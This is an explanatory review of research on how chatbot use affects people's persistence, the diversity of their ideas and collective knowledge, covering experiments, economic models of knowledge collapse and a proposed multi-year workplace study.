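Studies of reasoning mostly test whether people can still do a task after the chatbot is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments on mathematics and reading with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes of help from an AI, people did worse on their own and gave up sooner. The experiments don't show whether months of use would make these effects worse, or whether people would recover after a little practice.

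*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) followed students in a university course on mathematical proofs. Students who got AI tools earlier than their classmates earned higher homework marks while they had the tools, but scored about the same as their classmates on a later exam without AI. Students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse on the next exam, but less confident students also used it more, so the messages may not have caused the lower marks.

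Repeated use can have effects that a single-session study would miss. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with it came mainly from repeated exposure and less from personalised replies. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,400 people included a group that had no AI conversations, but it focused mainly on people's relationships and where they preferred to go for advice. We can't tell from either study whether people had started to frame their problems differently.

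*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to measuring both how long the effects last and how similar people's ideas become, but it is small and fairly old. In it, 61 students did creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object, on seven consecutive days. About half of them used ChatGPT on the middle five days. Their ideas were better than the other students' on those days, but most of this advantage had gone by day 7, when everyone worked without ChatGPT.

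Before anyone used ChatGPT, the ideas within each group were about equally similar, at 0.35 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirty days after the experiment, when everyone worked without ChatGPT, the former users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33. If this result holds up, the former users' ideas remained somewhat more alike even after they had lost the benefit of the chatbot.

This conclusion rests on only one task, thinking of uses for a sponge. With about 30 students in each group, a few people with similar ideas could noticeably raise the average similarity. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the benefit lasted. Its text reports no difference in novelty at the follow-up, but one of its tables shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users (*p* = 0.038).

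### Better work that is more alike

Similarity is a property of a group, so people's work can become more alike even as each person's work improves. Suppose five managers at one company each investigate one possible cause of the same late orders. In this invented example, there is a 30 percent chance that the cause is the software, 25 percent that it is staffing, 20 percent the warehouse layout, 15 percent the suppliers and 10 percent pay. If each manager picks a different cause, their average chance of being right is 20 percent, but one of them is certain to be right.

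Now suppose a chatbot points them all to the likelier causes, so that four investigate the software and one investigates staffing. Their average chance of being right rises to

(4 × 30 + 25) ÷ 5 = 29 percent,

but the chance that anyone finds the cause falls to 30 + 25 = 55 percent. The company is worse off because the managers share a problem and could have pooled what they found. Managers at five unrelated companies, each with their own late orders, would simply be better off.

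Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave an early demonstration of this pattern in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness by 9.0 percent. A useful story was one that suited its readers and might become a publishable book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, while those who had scored high gained almost nothing. The stories also became more alike. A story's average similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale when writers had access to one idea, and by 0.72 points when they had access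 to five. Each increase is roughly a tenth of the range of the unaided writers' scores, which was about 8 points.

Later studies have usually found an effect in the same direction. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average effect of *d* = 0.33, which is fairly small.

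The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transport, as opposed to listing uses for a paperclip. The manager's question is much more like the transport problem. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity continues in later tasks done without AI, but that part of their analysis is based on only a few studies.

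The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a reanalysis in which only 6 percent of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent of the ideas people produced without it. This figure needs some care because the toy task gave the most extreme result of several tasks, and the percentage depends on how different two toys must be to count as separate ideas.

Other large effects come from comparing human work with AI output rather than with the work of people who use AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found less variety in AI-generated ideas across five datasets, with effect sizes from 0.38 to 5.54. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. These comparisons suggest what would happen if people submitted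 a model's text unchanged, but users can also reject it, combine it with their own ideas or argue with it.

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a comparison between language models and web search. Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 wordings per topic. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7 percent less varied information than Google. This fits the finding that different models tend to give similar answers. However, a person who reads only the first search result may not see much variety on Google either.

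### When variety survives

How similar people's work becomes seems to depend heavily on whether a person or AI comes up with the initial ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes an experiment by Salas and Hosanagar, modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. The captions became more alike when AI generated ideas. When people wrote the captions and AI only helped to choose among them, the captions stayed about as varied as those from people working alone.

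*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found something similar for metaphors by native and non-native speakers of English. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors added more variety than native speakers' did, especially when the non-native speakers came up with them in their first language. AI-generated ideas reduced variety in both groups and left no detectable difference between them, but having AI refine people's own ideas preserved both the variety and the difference. Individual writers still had a reason to ask for AI ideas, because the ideas generally raised their ratings.

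AI can even increase variety. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote down ideas and then revised them with a model that asked questions. The revised ideas were more varied than the originals. A model that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas for unusual uses of objects but not their ideas for new products. According to the researchers, a new product has to meet a real need, so people first had to look for needs and problems, and could then use the suggestions as inspiration. People who do some of the framing themselves may therefore be less likely to end up with similar ideas.

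Users can also ask for variety directly. In an experiment on reusing waste, also described by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a crowd of people produced more novel proposals than one person working with AI in the ordinary way. The difference largely disappeared when the person told the model to tackle a different problem each time as well as propose a different solution. But five managers who each did this might still end up with the same list, because the instruction only makes each manager's own proposals differ from one another.

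Less variety can also mean that a group has found a good solution. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people with AI agents settled on good solutions faster than groups of only people or only AI. A group should agree once its search is over, but agreement is a problem if it comes before anyone has explored alternatives.

### Changes in language

Language is easier to collect than framings, so it could give early warning that people are becoming more alike. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts were more alike in complexity, and it was harder to tell their authors' politics, personality, gender or age. This protects privacy, but it could also hide useful signs, such as the missing words and simplified grammar that can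 appear early in Alzheimer's disease.

An AI-edited essay shows what the software did to the text, but its author may write as before without the software. Real-world studies have a similar weakness. According to Dolan, comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common show a small loss of variety, but some of the later work was presumably made with AI.

Speech would be a better test, because people seldom have a model's text in front of them when they talk. Researchers could compare recordings of people before and after they started using chatbots with recordings of people who never used them. They would still have to account for people picking up words that chatbots favour from other people.

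Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared thinking. A manager could pick up adjectives a chatbot often uses and still have an unusual view of the team. Differences in emphasis would be more informative. Sourati and colleagues cite an analysis of US Senate speeches about abortion, in which Democrats emphasised fairness and rights while Republicans emphasised purity and sexual morality. If such differences shrank among chatbot users but not among other people, that would suggest the users' framings were converging.

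### When people and models learn from each other

Sourati and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which models learn from people who have learned from earlier models. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a test of this loop that used real GPT usage data and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new GPT releases, although diversity rose in some periods. A new release also attracts new users and new uses, so a change in diversity at that point doesn't show that people had learned anything from the model.

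There is better evidence that people contribute less to shared sources when they can ask a chatbot. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites studies of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and of Wikipedia. Activity on Stack Overflow fell as people turned to AI, and people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The decline leaves future models less to learn from people, but it doesn't show that the remaining contributors think more alike.

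Simulations can follow the loop for many rounds, but they rely on assumptions about how people behave. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox. In the paradox, copying others takes less effort than learning first-hand, but copied information goes out of date when the world changes. As more people copy, fewer notice the changes, until copying is no more rewarding than learning first-hand. The population is then no better off than if nobody could copy.

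Collins and colleagues added an AI that learned from the population's average, and the paradox remained. It disappeared when people who had copied something that failed could go and learn for themselves. For example, the manager might try the chatbot's bonus scheme, see that orders were still late, and then trace a few of them. The outcome therefore depends on whether people notice failure, and a manager who blames the size of the bonus won't notice that the scheme itself has failed.

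Models can also learn from other models' output, and their performance can get worse as this text replaces human text in training, a problem called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports simulations in which having a variety of models helped. That is a reason to keep different models in use, but the simulations did not include users, who might object to what they read.

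### Economic models of knowledge collapse

Researchers use "knowledge collapse" in two ways. The Copenhagen researchers use it for a narrowing of the ideas people encounter. Acemoglu and colleagues use it in their economic model for a community's loss of the general knowledge everyone needs, whether or not its members think alike.

Their example is investing. An investor needs general knowledge about shares and bonds, and specific knowledge about their own circumstances. They learn both by studying, and some of the general knowledge reaches other people. An AI that gives good personal advice makes studying less worthwhile. Each person is better off at first, but the community learns less.

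Let *X* be how precisely the community knows the general facts, *c* what people's efforts add in one period, and *v* how much the world changes before the next. The model then gives

1 ÷ *X*(next) = 1 ÷ (*X* + *c*) + *v*.

With the invented values *X* = 4, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so *X* stays at 4. If AI halves people's contribution, *c*, to 0.5 and nothing else changes, *X* falls but levels off at about 2.9 instead of collapsing.

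In the model, specific knowledge is worth less when general knowledge is poor, so people respond to a loss of general knowledge by studying even less, which causes a further loss. If they cut their effort sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this result is conditional. Under the model's formula for the burden of effort, a community that has lost nearly all its general knowledge fails to recover only if halving the reward for studying would cut studying to less than a sixteenth of its previous level. If people respond less strongly, knowledge starts to recover. Someone who studies out of curiosity or for an exam probably won't respond that strongly.

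The model also assumes that personal advice has no value without general knowledge, which is too strong for a manager who only needs to hear that the scheduling tool is losing orders. The main version further assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is hard to accept, at least for mathematics, now that models prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues consider another version in which AI produces new knowledge as an imperfect substitute for human effort. In that version, some general knowledge survives even in the worst case.

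In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in each of the model's generations are identical and that the generations never overlap. Real communities include people who like learning for its own sake, and grandparents who can teach what they know. Robbins argues that adding a grandmother would change the model's main results about stability.

Another economic model more directly addresses the worry that everyone uses the same few chatbots. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare one global AI that combines people's beliefs with several local ones that each learn from a nearby group or a particular topic. The local AIs improve learning in every situation modeled, while replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably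 improves learning across a broad range of situations. These are mathematical results about assumed learners, and they don't show how closely real users of ChatGPT or Claude resemble those learners.

### A study that could show whether shifts add up

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that some effects of chatbots, including those on what people know and how they form beliefs, become visible only after prolonged use. To detect a gradual change in framing, researchers would need to follow whole groups for perhaps two years. Randomly assigning individuals wouldn't be enough, because people who don't use a chatbot can pick up its ideas from colleagues who do.

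Researchers could instead assign whole workplaces to one of four conditions: no chatbot, a chatbot that stays the same throughout, the same chatbot retrained every three months on what its users write, or a chatbot that asks for the user's own account of a problem before replying. Every three months, employees would spend an hour without AI describing a few unfamiliar problems, including what they thought the question was and what they would want to find out. Judges who didn't know which condition each person was in would count how many framings that person considered and how much colleagues' framings overlapped. Nobody would use a chatbot for the last three months of the study.

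If framings became a little more alike in every round, the shifts would be adding up. If variety dropped at the start and then stayed the same, that would suggest people had picked up a habit once. Comparing the retrained chatbot with the unchanged one would show whether feedback made the narrowing worse, and the last three months would show whether the narrowing continued after people stopped using the chatbots.

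Variety is measured across a group, so each workplace provides only one score, however many people it employs. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.5 between two conditions would require about 63 workplaces in each. With 20 people per workplace, the four conditions would need about 5,000 people, compared with 3,160 in the eight-week persuasion experiment. The hardest part might be keeping the first group away from chatbots at home, but people do sometimes agree to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants gave up AI for a while, and two weeks after the experiment ended they were still using it less than before.
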